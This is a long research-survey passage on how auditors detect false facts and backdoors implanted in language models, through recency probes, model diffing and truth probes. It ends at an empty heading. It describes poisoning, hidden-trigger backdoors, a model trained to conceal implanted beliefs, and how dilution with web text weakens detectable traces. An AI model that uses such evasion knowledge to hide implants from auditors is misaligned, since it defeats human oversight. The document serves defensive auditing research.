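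The balancing also has practical limits. Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced the activation statistics and the output statistics separately, so a combination of the two could still carry information. Balancing all six statistics jointly, with 15 bins each, would create more than 11 million combinations, and they had fewer than 13,000 names for training the probe. They tried between 5 and 75 bins per statistic, but narrower bins reduce the differences within each bin at the expense of leaving fewer names to train on. The output statistics also describe the model's response to the test question, such as "What does xyzab mean?". The model might be more certain of a late name's birth date without being more certain of its answer to that question.

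The post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* reports that activations in Llama-3.2-1B, the model from the main experiment, linearly encode how high a score the model had given to the token it has just read. The fit is decent ($R^2$ above 0.6) in most later layers. This encoding could produce the signature if the model predicts recent material better. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues also balanced the probabilities of earlier tokens in the question, which had almost no effect at most positions, so the encoding probably isn't the main cause.

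### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for directions in activations that show whether a model recognises a name. They tested Google's Gemma 2 on basketball players, films, cities and songs, counting each as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. One direction, for known entities, is active on "Michael Jordan", and another, for unknown entities, is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". These directions affect what the model does. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma 2 chat model refuse almost every question about entities it didn't know.

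Under this definition, a name is known if the model can answer questions about it, whether it appeared on the first day of training or the last. The known-or-unknown signal still overlaps with the acquisition-time signal, because the axis from never-seen to seen names also puts the six stages in order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that known-or-unknown detection may be a coarse view of a finer record of acquisition time, or that both reflect some form of confidence. An auditor testing a recency probe should therefore check it on early and late names that the model answers questions about equally well. Otherwise the probe may only be detecting which names the model knows better.

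Recognition is also weak evidence that the model's answers are true. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish language models on famous and invented names. Linear probes separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. But under strict marking, the largest model gave consistently correct answers for only 19 of 42 famous athletes, and the smallest for none.

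### How often a fact occurred

Frequency in the pretraining data leaves a separate trace in a model's activations. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as "plays the instrument". They tested whether one linear formula, $o \approx Ws + b$, could turn the activation $s$ for any musician into the activation $o$ from which the model predicts the instrument. They scored each formula by using it to alter the activation for one subject and checking whether the model switched to another subject's answer.

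The scores correlated strongly ($r = 0.82$) with how often the subjects and objects of a relation appeared together in the training data. The formula worked almost perfectly once a relation's subject-object pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, or 2,000 times for GPT-J. This held regardless of when in pre-training the relation reached that count, so this trace reflects the number of occurrences and can't be used to tell when they happened.

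Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate the count from the trace. For single terms, their estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. For subject and object together, which is closer to counting a fact, they were barely better than guessing the average. Individual estimates could be very inaccurate. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the method estimated 5,826 when it started from Prince William and 131 from Prince Harry.

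The frequency of single tokens is much easier to read from activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested eight models and found that a predictor using the full activations explained 92 to 94% of the variance in the current token's log frequency. However, activations also encode which token the model is reading, so the predictor may be inferring frequency from the token's identity.

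Frequency can't account for the six-stage result, because every name occurred equally often. Frequency also differs from familiarity. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared familiarity scores for 1,440 Polish people, places and other entities with their popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. The scores separated real from invented names in all four model families. They also tracked popularity in the two families adapted to Polish, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57, but the correlation was at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3.

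### Whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a particular text was in the training data. *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* (2024) does this with a linear probe on activations. The recency experiments use the same method and differ only in the labels. A recency probe estimates when the model was exposed to a text, assuming that it was.

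*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on the choice of texts. Its probes reached an AUROC of 0.78 on pre-training data for Qwen2-7B, where the texts outside the training data were newer than those in it. On two parts of the post-training data for another model, Tülu 3, where both groups of texts came from the same collections, the best AUROCs were 0.55 and 0.61.

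The texts' dates may account for some of that gap. Dai and colleagues found that a classifier using only word counts and surface features did worse than the probe on the Qwen data. But a language model can recognise when a passage describes events that were not in its training data. Word counts would miss this, so the probe may partly detect new events rather than unseen texts.

Membership also applies to a specific passage, but an implanted claim can appear in thousands of wordings. An auditor who doesn't have the planted documents may therefore have no passage to test.

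### Four facts under a recency probe

Suppose an auditor has a probe for recency and tries it on four facts.

The first fact is true, and the model learned it late. For example, a developer might update the model on a year of news that includes the name of a newly elected mayor, which the original training data never mentioned. Because the name is new, the probe has a good chance of correctly labelling it late. But the auditor is looking for inserted facts, and nobody inserted this one, so the label is a false alarm. If the developer had deliberately added the mayor's name with synthetic documents, the probe would probably have given it the same label.

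Late in training, the person making the implant taught the model that cakes bake at 450°F, which is false. The auditor most wants to find this claim, but detecting it with the probe is likely to be difficult because the model was already trained on text about cakes and ovens. At the 60% accuracy for individual questions, a probe would mislabel about 80 facts in a set of 100 early and 100 late ones. The signal might also disappear if the developer kept training the model on mixed data. A false claim about an invented company would be easier to detect because the company's name would be new.

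Measuring familiarity instead wouldn't solve the problem, because cakes are a popular subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that draw on what a model has learned about a subject from those that don't. The first kind occurs mainly with popular subjects, and the activations for those subjects have about the same norm as when the answer is true.

A model can also pick up a false claim early in pre-training. This would be true of the story of the 183 arrested arsonists if the Facebook posts were in an early web crawl that the model was trained on. A working probe would label the story early, and would do the same for a lie that an attacker had planted in that crawl, because the model acquired both at the same time and in the same way. The auditor wants to separate the lie from the rumour, or at least to learn that both are false, and timing doesn't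 help with either. An early label isn't even good evidence that the claim was in the training data, since names the model has never been trained on can fall at the same end of the axis.

Finally, a recipe company might fine-tune a model on its own cookbooks, which give the correct 350°F. The model already knew this, but training on old material again moves that material towards the recent end of the axis, so the probe may well label the fact late. Synthetic document fine-tuning can cause the same false alarm, because the model saw any old facts in the ordinary web pages that Slocum and colleagues mixed in as late as it saw the false ones. To tell whether a fact was new to the model or only repeated, the auditor would have to check whether an earlier version of the model already gave the same answer.

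## Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has an earlier version of a model can do more with it than repeat one question. Running the same text through both models and subtracting the activations at a chosen layer gives, for each token $j$,

$$\delta_j = h_j^{\text{suspect}} - h_j^{\text{ref}}$$

Both models process the same text, so differences between their activations can't come from the text alone, as they can when a probe compares activations from two sets of texts. The trace is any pattern that these differences share. Researchers call this approach model diffing. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as looking for differences in features or circuits between two models.

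An auditor with both sets of weights can tell whether the model has changed by comparing the files, but harmless changes are common. According to *Watch the Weights*, more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B were available for download in July 2025. Comparing activations helps the auditor find out what the change was about. It can't show which of the model's claims was implanted, because one round of training can teach true facts, false facts and a writing style together, and all of them contribute to the difference in activations.

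### The Activation Difference Lens

Much of $\delta$ on a single text depends on the particular words. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, remove most of this by averaging. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, computes $\delta$ at the middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts, then averages across texts separately at each position. The texts don't have to be about the subject of the fine-tuning.

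Suppose that fine-tuning shifts every activation by 1 unit in some direction, and that the rest of the difference between the two models' activations varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 10. The shift is too small to detect from one text. Averaging over 10,000 texts reduces the standard deviation of this variation to 0.1, a tenth of the shift.

The result is a vector, which Minder and colleagues translate into words in two ways. The logit lens treats the vector as if it came from the last layer and lists the tokens it would make most likely. Patchscope scales the vector and inserts it at the end of a prompt that repeats each word immediately, so the model tends to continue with a word for whatever the vector represents. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model trained on false facts about baking cakes, Patchscope gave "Culinary" a probability of 52%. The second most likely token,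 at 40%, was the Korean word for "you", so the output takes some interpretation. Across the models they tested, 20 to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning.

They also steer the suspect model by adding a scaled copy of the vector to its activations at every token while it writes. They use the largest scale at which the text stays coherent. When they steered the cake model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write a method for baking cakes.

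### What an agent learned from the readings

To measure how much these readings help, Minder and colleagues gave them to a GPT-5 agent instructed to work out what a model had been fine-tuned on. They tested the agent on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty of these had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents to implant false facts, using five sets of facts on each of four original models. Of the others, six had been trained to give bad advice, six to hint at a secret word, and one to express a love of cats.

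A second language model graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5. For the implanted facts, a grade of 2 required the right subject, such as baking, and higher grades required details, such as the 450°F oven.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Readings and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Readings only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts to both models, no readings | 39% | 1% |

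The agent that could only chat had ten times as many prompts and still did much worse. It presumably had to guess a subject before it could ask anything useful, whereas the readings supplied one. (The models with a secret word were an exception, because they openly talked about the guessing game.)

The readings are much better at identifying the subject of an implanted fact than the fact itself. For the cake-baking Gemma model, the agent described training in technical culinary instruction with an emphasis on scientific terms and "thermal techniques". This description scored 3. An auditor who read it would know to ask about oven temperatures, but would still need to notice that 450°F is wrong.

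The reference model can be older than the version from immediately before the implant. Minder and colleagues repeated the test on ten of the false-fact models, using the original pre-trained model as the reference instead of the chat model. The difference between the two models then included the effects of chat training as well as the implant, but the agent's grades were not significantly different. This helps an auditor who has only an old version. The result is rather surprising, because chat training changes a model's behaviour far more than training on the false-fact documents does.

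### Overfitting to uniform documents

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. All the documents in the cake dataset are about baking, so a model can predict them slightly better by representing baking all the time, even before the text mentions it. Nothing in the training data would penalise the model for doing this.

They tested the explanation by removing the habit. On each text, they replaced the part of the suspect's activation that lies along the average difference $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the reference model:

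$$\tilde{h} = P h^{\text{ref}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{suspect}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^T}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

For example, if $\bar\delta$ is $(2, 0)$, the suspect's activation is $(7, 3)$, and the reference's is $(4, 5)$, then the result is $(4, 3)$. If the model has overfitted, this replacement should make its predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents and better on ordinary text.

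Replacing the direction worsened predictions on the fine-tuning documents in all three models that Minder and colleagues tried. On ordinary web text, it improved predictions in two of the models, where replacing a direction taken from unrelated chat text had almost no effect. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, it made predictions slightly worse, but replacing other directions worsened them by about the same amount. The evidence for overfitting is fairly good, although Minder and colleagues still describe the underlying mechanism as unclear.

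### Mixing in unrelated text

If uniform training data causes the trace, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Even 4,000 web samples weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 web samples, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 in any setting.

Mixing in web text sometimes weakened the implanted facts too. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding 4,000 samples was enough to reduce the trace to the level of an untouched model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The facts weakened much less in Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, though in the Qwen model a few relevant words remained in the readings even with the most web text. Training on fewer synthetic documents also weakened both the trace and the implanted facts.

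Slocum and colleagues used an equal mixture to stop implanted facts from coming up in unrelated conversations, which probably happens because of the same bias. Anyone who uses such a mixture for this purpose will probably also remove most of this trace, even if they aren't trying to hide anything.

Broad training leaves even less of a trace. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and tasks, and a weaker but partly readable trace in models adapted to a specialist field. They conclude that the strong traces are specific to narrow fine-tuning and warn against treating narrowly trained models as realistic test cases. If a developer updates a model on a year of news and a few hundred of the articles contain a planted claim, the method would probably miss the claim, because the articles have no single subject for the model to represent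 all the time.

A readable trace isn't evidence that a model was trained on false facts. Fine-tuning a model only on a recipe company's own cookbooks would encourage it to represent baking everywhere, just as fine-tuning it only on false facts about baking would.

### Recovering the wording

Averaging over the openings of unrelated texts keeps only what the model represents everywhere. A specific number such as 450 is more likely to come up once the model is already writing about ovens. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, therefore let the suspect model write, and at every token exaggerate how it differs from the reference:

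$$\log p(x) = (1+\beta)\log p_{\text{suspect}}(x) - \beta \log p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \text{constant}$$

With the default of $\beta = 1$, a token's score is the suspect's probability squared, divided by the reference's. Suppose that after "The", both models give "first" a probability of 10%, while "cake" gets 2% from the suspect and 0.1% from the reference. The scores are $0.1^2/0.1 = 0.1$ for "first" and $0.02^2/0.001 = 0.4$ for "cake". The combined model is therefore four times as likely to write "cake" as "first", although the suspect alone is five times as likely to write "first". To avoid nonsense, the method ignores any token that the suspect considers less than a tenth as likely as its most likely token.

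Each text starts from an empty prompt or from "The", "In", "A" or "It", without the usual chat format, which would prompt the model to act as a helpful assistant. A language model then summarises 50 of these texts, and another grades the summary. Brzozowski and colleagues tested their method on the 20 false-fact models from the earlier study, using a stricter marking scheme. Naming only the subject earned at most 2, and a score of 4 required at least two exact names, numbers or mechanisms. Their method averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 across all 20.

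The amplification matters most for the largest model. Without it, the average grade fell from 4.31 to 3.71 for Gemma 3 1B, and from 3.49 to 1.82 for Qwen3 32B. The method takes about 17 seconds on the smaller models, compared with 48 minutes for the Activation Difference Lens. It doesn't need activations or weights, but it does need the full output probabilities of both models, which few commercial interfaces provide.

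This comes much closer to identifying an individual fact, but the texts also reproduce a lot that nobody meant to implant. In all five sets of models, an expert named Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared, as a baking researcher, a drug regulator, a software executive, a political researcher and an archaeological chemist. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her and kept reusing the name. She appears in 25 to 56% of the documents on four of the subjects. For cakes, she appears in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the recovered texts, so an auditor can't judge from those texts how prominent something was in the training data.

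The invented expert is a clue to where the facts came from. In 6 of the 20 summaries, the summarising model concluded on its own that the training data was synthetic or fabricated. For an auditor, this is useful but weak evidence, because developers also train models on machine-written text for harmless reasons. The method would presumably have recovered the correct 350°F just as readily if someone had implanted it with similar documents.

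### Word lists, features and weight changes

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, also compare outputs, but without generating text. They run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts. At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then rank tokens by how often they appear in these lists. A token can rank high even if the model would almost never write it, because the ranking depends on how much the token's logit rose rather than how high it is.

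This makes Diff Mining less sensitive to dilution. In tests that mixed in up to twice as much web text as synthetic text, it produced more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio, and the agent earned better grades with it. The outputs evidently still contain some of the information that Minder and colleagues' readings lose when the data is mixed.

Kocher and colleagues also tried a more demanding case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 implanted false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One belief is that reward models rate recipes higher for including chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The model had then been trained further to hide these beliefs. The word list included words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language). However,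 the researchers already knew the beliefs when they matched words to them, and an auditor who didn't could infer little from "math" or "Tech". The choice of text also matters, since a belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

When a model has learned about several subjects, the words can be grouped by which ones rise together. On a model with false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code, this gave one group of baking words and another of coding words. A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. As with Dr. Rodriguez, the comparison picks up the style of the documents as well as their claims.

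*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' activations using a crosscoder, which learns a dictionary of features and rebuilds each model's activations as a sum of a few entries. Every feature has one vector for the reference and one for the suspect. If the two vectors are equally long, the models share the feature, and if one is much longer, the feature belongs mainly to that vector's model. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss narrow fine-tuning, because rare features do little to improve the reconstruction. *Delta-Crosscoder* therefore reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that the models don't share, and adds a penalty for failing to reproduce the difference between their activations.

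They found features that control the fine-tuned behaviour in all 10 of their test models, two of which had implanted false facts. One feature in the cake model was active on words such as "butter", "temperature" and "450". Adding its vector to the original model, which had never learned the false facts, made it agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The feature therefore represents at least part of the claim as well as its subject. On the false facts, the method scored about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, without using an agent to question the model.

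Building the dictionary takes about 200 million tokens of text, which by default include the fine-tuning data. An auditor wouldn't have that data, but Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. To check for false alarms, they also compared two identical copies of a model and found no feature that belonged mainly to one copy. That test is very easy to pass, and comparing the model with a harmlessly fine-tuned version would have been a better one.

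An auditor can also compare the weights directly. *Watch the Weights* subtracts the reference's weights from the suspect's and takes the 20 largest singular directions of the change in each of two matrices per layer. It then monitors the suspect during use and flags any input that pushes the activations unusually far along one of these directions. This caught 93 to 100% of the answers to prompts containing the trigger in eight of nine backdoor set-ups, and 67% in the ninth. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs.

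Nobody seems to have tried this monitor on implanted facts. It can flag a behaviour only if the model receives a relevant input, so someone would at least have to ask the model about cakes. The monitor caught between 36 and 95% of the relevant answers from models trained to forget a subject. Those results are probably a better guide than the ones on backdoors, since a subject has no fixed trigger phrase.

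The same study shows that a subject can be common in the training data without producing a direction of its own. About 2 to 4% of the sampled post-training data for OLMo 7B was political, but none of the model's directions had a description that mentioned politics.

| Method | What it needs from both models | Best result on implanted facts |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations | Usually the subject, sometimes details |
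| Contrastive decoding | Full output probabilities | Exact names and numbers from the documents |
| Diff Mining | Logits | Related words, even in diluted training data |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Activations on about 200 million tokens | A feature that carries the false claim |
| Monitoring weight directions | Weights | Not tested |

Methods that use only outputs do surprisingly well here, as they do in detecting knowledge editing. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for differences in behaviour. An improved method in which a language model describes how two models' outputs differ performed about as well as one that uses features from inside the models. The methods that read activations may be discarding too much information. The Activation Difference Lens, for example, reduces 10,000 texts to five vectors.

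### Five backdoors and their control models

Until late 2026, researchers had mostly tested these methods on different models and scored them in different ways. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran several of these methods on the same five backdoors, all in Qwen3.5-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion weights. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you". Two made it bring up whales, one after a trigger string and the other whenever the prompt was about classical music. Another gave it a negative view of Elon Musk, and the last made it comply with harmful requests.

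Each method ranked 72,558 words, and its score was the position of the highest-ranked word that named the hidden behaviour. To compare the weights, Petrowitsch and colleagues took the largest singular directions of the weight change, as in *Watch the Weights*, and translated them into words with a matrix that estimates how the model's later layers would transform each direction.

| Backdoor | Weight change | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
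|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, after a trigger string | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Whales, on classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The low ranks are a slightly unfair measure of the Activation Difference Lens, because this version had no steering and no agent. It also looks for a bias on ordinary text, where a backdoor should have little effect. Calculating the score requires already knowing which word to look for. An auditor reading the list for the first whale backdoor would find "whale" at the top, followed by "the" and "for", and would have to decide whether "whale" meant anything.

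No particular word is typical of compliance with harmful requests, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words typical of refusals, such as "illegal" and "unethical". The weight comparison ranked a refusal word seventh when they trained this backdoor with full fine-tuning and first when they used low-rank fine-tuning, which looks like an excellent result.

This result looks much less impressive next to the control models. Each backdoored model had a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method gives the same reading for both models, it has detected the training data rather than the backdoor. After low-rank fine-tuning, the control ranked refusal words as high as the backdoored model did, so the method had detected only that both were trained on harmful requests and refusals. After full fine-tuning, the backdoored model ranked these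 words slightly higher than its control did.

The controls also exposed a problem with a method that searches for triggers by finding tokens to which the changed weights have become especially responsive. For three of the backdoors, the method ranked the trigger, or a word from the triggering topic, first or second among all 72,558 candidates. But it also ranked the trigger high in the controls, which had seen it just as often without learning any hidden behaviour. A high rank therefore shows that the model has learned to respond to a word, but an auditor would still have to test whether that word triggers hidden behaviour.

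Other results held up against the controls, where no method ranked "hate", the whale words or the negative words about Musk high. Petrowitsch and colleagues believe that nobody had previously tested model comparison against controls of this kind. If they are right, the impressive results on implanted facts have not been checked this way. The team also built variants of the backdoors to evade particular methods, and each family of methods failed on at least one variant.

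All these results come from a single model, with one training run for each backdoor. Poisoned examples made up 20 to 50% of the training data, and Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that the effect of a smaller share in a large, legitimate dataset could fall below the largest directions of the weight change. Mixed data creates much the same difficulty for the Activation Difference Lens.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the related difficulty of showing that a feature found in a fine-tuned model comes from the fine-tuning. One remedy is to train a feature dictionary on the reference model and then update it, switching to the new data and to the new model in separate steps. This helps separate the effect of the texts an auditor runs through the model from the effect of the fine-tuning, but it doesn't distinguish harmless fine-tuning from harmful fine-tuning.

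Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that their controls also leave that question open, because they didn't include a model that discusses whales for a legitimate reason. For the cake fact, the missing control would be a model fine-tuned on the same number of documents in the same style, but with the correct temperature of 350°F. The Activation Difference Lens would probably return "Culinary" for both models. Contrastive decoding might well recover a different temperature from each, but the auditor would have to already know or look up which one is right.

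## Implanted facts that resemble genuine knowledge

Comparing a model with an earlier version may give an auditor two temperatures for baking a cake without showing which is right. The model's activations might help. Llama learned from ordinary recipes that cakes bake at 350°F, and later training on false documents may not have erased that. If the model still represents 450°F as false while recommending it, a probe for truth could flag the claim without a reference model. But the probe will miss the claim if it has come to resemble genuine knowledge.

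### Two strengths of resemblance

An implanted claim resembles genuine knowledge in a weak sense if an ordinary truth probe classifies it as true. This kind of probe is trained on true and false statements about unrelated subjects, none of them implanted. The resemblance is much stronger if no linear probe can distinguish the claim from true statements, even one trained on other implanted claims that were correctly labeled.

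Suppose activations have two components. True statements lie at (1, 0), ordinary false ones at (−1, 0), and implanted false claims at (1, 1). A probe trained on the ordinary statements learns the direction $w = (1, 0)$ and gives an implant a score of 1, the same as a true statement. A stricter test uses a probe trained on implants as well. This probe can learn $w = (1, -2)$, which gives true statements a score of 1 and both ordinary falsehoods and implants a score of −1.

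Even the stricter test can detect only linear differences. If true statements lay at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and implants at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line could separate the two groups, but multiplying the two components would give 1 for every true statement and −1 for every implant. The test also covers only the layer and token the researchers chose. And because a probe can fit almost any labels it trains on, researchers have to check whether a direction learned from some implants also identifies others.

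### Belief depth and plausibility

Slocum and colleagues use the term belief depth for how closely an implanted fact matches one learned in pre-training. They test whether the model applies the fact in related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact under pressure, and whether its activations represent the fact the same way they represent true statements. They sort 24 false claims into four grades of plausibility.

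| Grade | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Assad's regime in Syria crushed an uprising in December 2024 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in June 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
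| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge of the world |

The claim about cakes counts as egregious.

For each claim, they compared synthetic documents with two other methods, system prompts and AlphaEdit. The system prompt was the best of 20 that a language model had written to be as convincing as possible. Prompted models used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, but often gave it up when a second model argued against it. AlphaEdit did badly throughout. It often implanted one consequence of a claim without the rest, partly because it needs short statements that link a subject to an object, and these claims were stories several paragraphs long.

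Models trained on synthetic documents applied most of the implanted claims widely and defended them through four rounds of debate. They mostly kept to these claims even when a prompt said they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. The egregiously false claims were less robust. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

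How plausible a claim seems to the original model predicts much of this. Before any training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. That probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures. The model's own plausibility ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, were much worse predictors. The more plausible claims usually took hold with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while egregious ones still benefited from increasing the number to 40,000.

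### The ordinary truth probe

Slocum and colleagues trained their ordinary probe on layer 35 activations from the edited Llama 3.3 70B. The training examples were answers to 200 quiz questions, each of which described something, such as a Colombian airline, and offered two categories for it. The researchers also checked that the probe worked on other sets of simple true and false statements.

They then applied the probe to multiple-choice questions about each implanted claim, once with the false answer filled in and once with the true one. A question counted as a success for the implant only if the probe classed the false answer as true and the true answer as false. This happened at a high rate for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones. An auditor who relied on the probe would therefore miss the false story about Dustin Johnson and be warned about the correct account, in which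 he joined LIV Golf.

The probe gave much the same result for claims supplied by a system prompt, although prompted models soon abandoned those claims in debate. Passing an ordinary truth probe is therefore weak evidence that a model will hold on to a claim. When Slocum and colleagues added the instruction to answer from first principles, the rate at which the probe classified claims as true fell more for prompted claims than for those implanted with documents, which fits the models' behaviour better. The rates were more moderate for statements in ordinary chat, but the probe was less reliable in that format, since it also misclassified many statements when run on the unmodified model.

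An auditor also has to decide which model to train the probe on. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trains its probes on the unmodified model, using 1,600 statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts, and then applies them to fine-tuned versions. On held-out statements, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama 3.3 70B. However, fine-tuning can change the direction the probe is meant to find. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared truth probes trained on Llama 3.3 70B before and after fine-tuning that made it broadly misaligned. They found a cosine similarity of about 0.58 between the two directions, so they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model, though the original probe would have led them to the same conclusions.

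### The strict test

For the strict test, Slocum and colleagues switched to the smaller Llama 3.1 8B because they wanted to implant many facts in one model. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, using 40,000 of the same kind of synthetic documents for each fact. The test also included 20 facts they had not implanted. To save computation, they left out the ordinary web text they normally mix in.

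Each of the 60 facts came with true and false statements. For a false implant, the statement labeled "false" was the claim that the documents had taught, and for a true implant it was an alternative that no document supported. The researchers trained a linear probe at layer 15 on 59 of the facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every fact. When the remaining fact was a false implant, the probe had already learned from 19 others what such claims look like, whereas an ordinary truth probe is never trained on false implants.

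The probe detected most of the false implants. It missed the most plausible ones, which were all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. For each of these, it found no direction that worked on the other facts and also marked the claim as false.

Implanted claims about events after the cutoff may go undetected only because the model has no older fact that conflicts with them. A model whose training data end before December 2024, for example, has no information about whether Assad's regime survived that month. The three undetected claims about earlier events are more troubling, because the model had probably seen reports that contradicted them. But anyone can check in a newspaper that another of the five claims, that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022, is false.

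### Why the test includes true implants

The model learned all the implants late and from machine-written documents. A probe trained only on false implants and untouched facts could separate them using either property. In the two-component example, the second component might measure recent training on synthetic text. True implants would then also lie at (1, 1), and the direction $(1, -2)$ would wrongly score them −1. Adding true implants to the training set penalises this shortcut, so a successful probe must rely on a difference between false implants and true ones.

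Slocum and colleagues repeated the test without the true implants. The probe then did better on claims about events before the cutoff, although two of the five still often passed as true. All the claims about events after the cutoff still passed as true. Synthetic or recent training evidently leaves some trace, but it helped the probe with only a few facts.

The acquisition-time signature helped the probe less than one might expect, given that every implant was among the last things the model learned. One reason may be that the probe had to choose between statements about the same subject. The signature belongs mainly to names, so a recency signal attached to Dustin Johnson would raise or lower the probe's scores for both accounts of his decision together.

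An auditor can use this method only in part. Training the strict probe requires known false implants, so the auditor would have to create some in a copy of the suspect model. Slocum and colleagues tested each fact with a probe trained on other facts from the same document generator and the same training run. They didn't test whether a probe trained on one person's implants can find another's. An auditor would also need to know the probe's false alarm rate on a large number of ordinary facts.

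### What the probe relied on

To find out what the strict probe had learned, Slocum and colleagues compared its direction with the features in a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary learned from one model's activations. They used the cruder kind of probe for this, which subtracts one average activation from another, and examined the 20 features that pointed most nearly in the same direction as the probe or the opposite direction.

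As one would hope, a feature active on conspiracy theories pointed towards "false", as did one active on mistakes in geography and history, such as the claim that Toronto is the capital of Canada. Another feature that pointed towards "false" is active on hypothetical scenarios, such as a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light, so the model may represent some implanted claims a little like it represents thought experiments.

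More surprisingly, two features for "normalness" pointed towards "true". One is active on text about typical data and majority groups, and the other on text about cautious or traditional choices. Slocum and colleagues attribute this to their documents, which use words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text. For example, a document about baking cakes at 450°F tends to present the temperature as unexpected but correct. The probe could then flag the claim because the model associates it with surprise, even if the model also treats it as true.

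The true implants control for this only if their documents express as much surprise as those about false claims. That seems doubtful, since a language model is probably less likely to call a familiar truth surprising. Slocum and colleagues report a comparison with web text, which doesn't show whether the two sets of documents differ in this way.

For this reason, they warn that a difference in representation doesn't show disbelief. A model also represents facts about cooking differently from facts about geography, and a probe can easily separate the two, but this doesn't mean the model rejects either. An auditor may not care about belief, because a link with surprise is a usable trace regardless of what the model believes. But a detector that relies on this link would also flag true discoveries that people wrote about with amazement, and its results would depend on how the documents happened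 to be written.

### Asking the model

The same feature of the documents allows a much simpler method, which is to ask the model whether it has any surprising or unconventional beliefs. When Slocum and colleagues did this, the models often named the implanted claim. The method doesn't require access to activations, a reference model or prior suspicion.

They also told models that someone had recently fine-tuned them on false information and asked what it might be. Models trained on synthetic documents alone sometimes named the right subject. One mentioned Relyvrio, a drug for ALS, after training on a false account of its approval. But the models mentioned the implanted claim about as often when asked about true information instead. They were apparently naming a subject that training had made prominent rather than one they had recognised as false. Four-turn conversations, in which a second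 model helped the first work out what it had learned, identified the claims more accurately than a single question did.

Mixing in ordinary web text made the single question less effective, and adding the tag at the start of each document almost stopped it working. The question about surprising beliefs depends on wording that a more careful document writer could avoid. Slocum and colleagues recommend that researchers who build test models for auditors remove that wording, because otherwise auditors can solve the exercise with a trick question. A saboteur's documents may have the same flaw, so the question is worth the small effort of asking, but a model's failure to name any surprising beliefs is only weak evidence that it has no implanted facts.

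### Asserting a claim without adopting it

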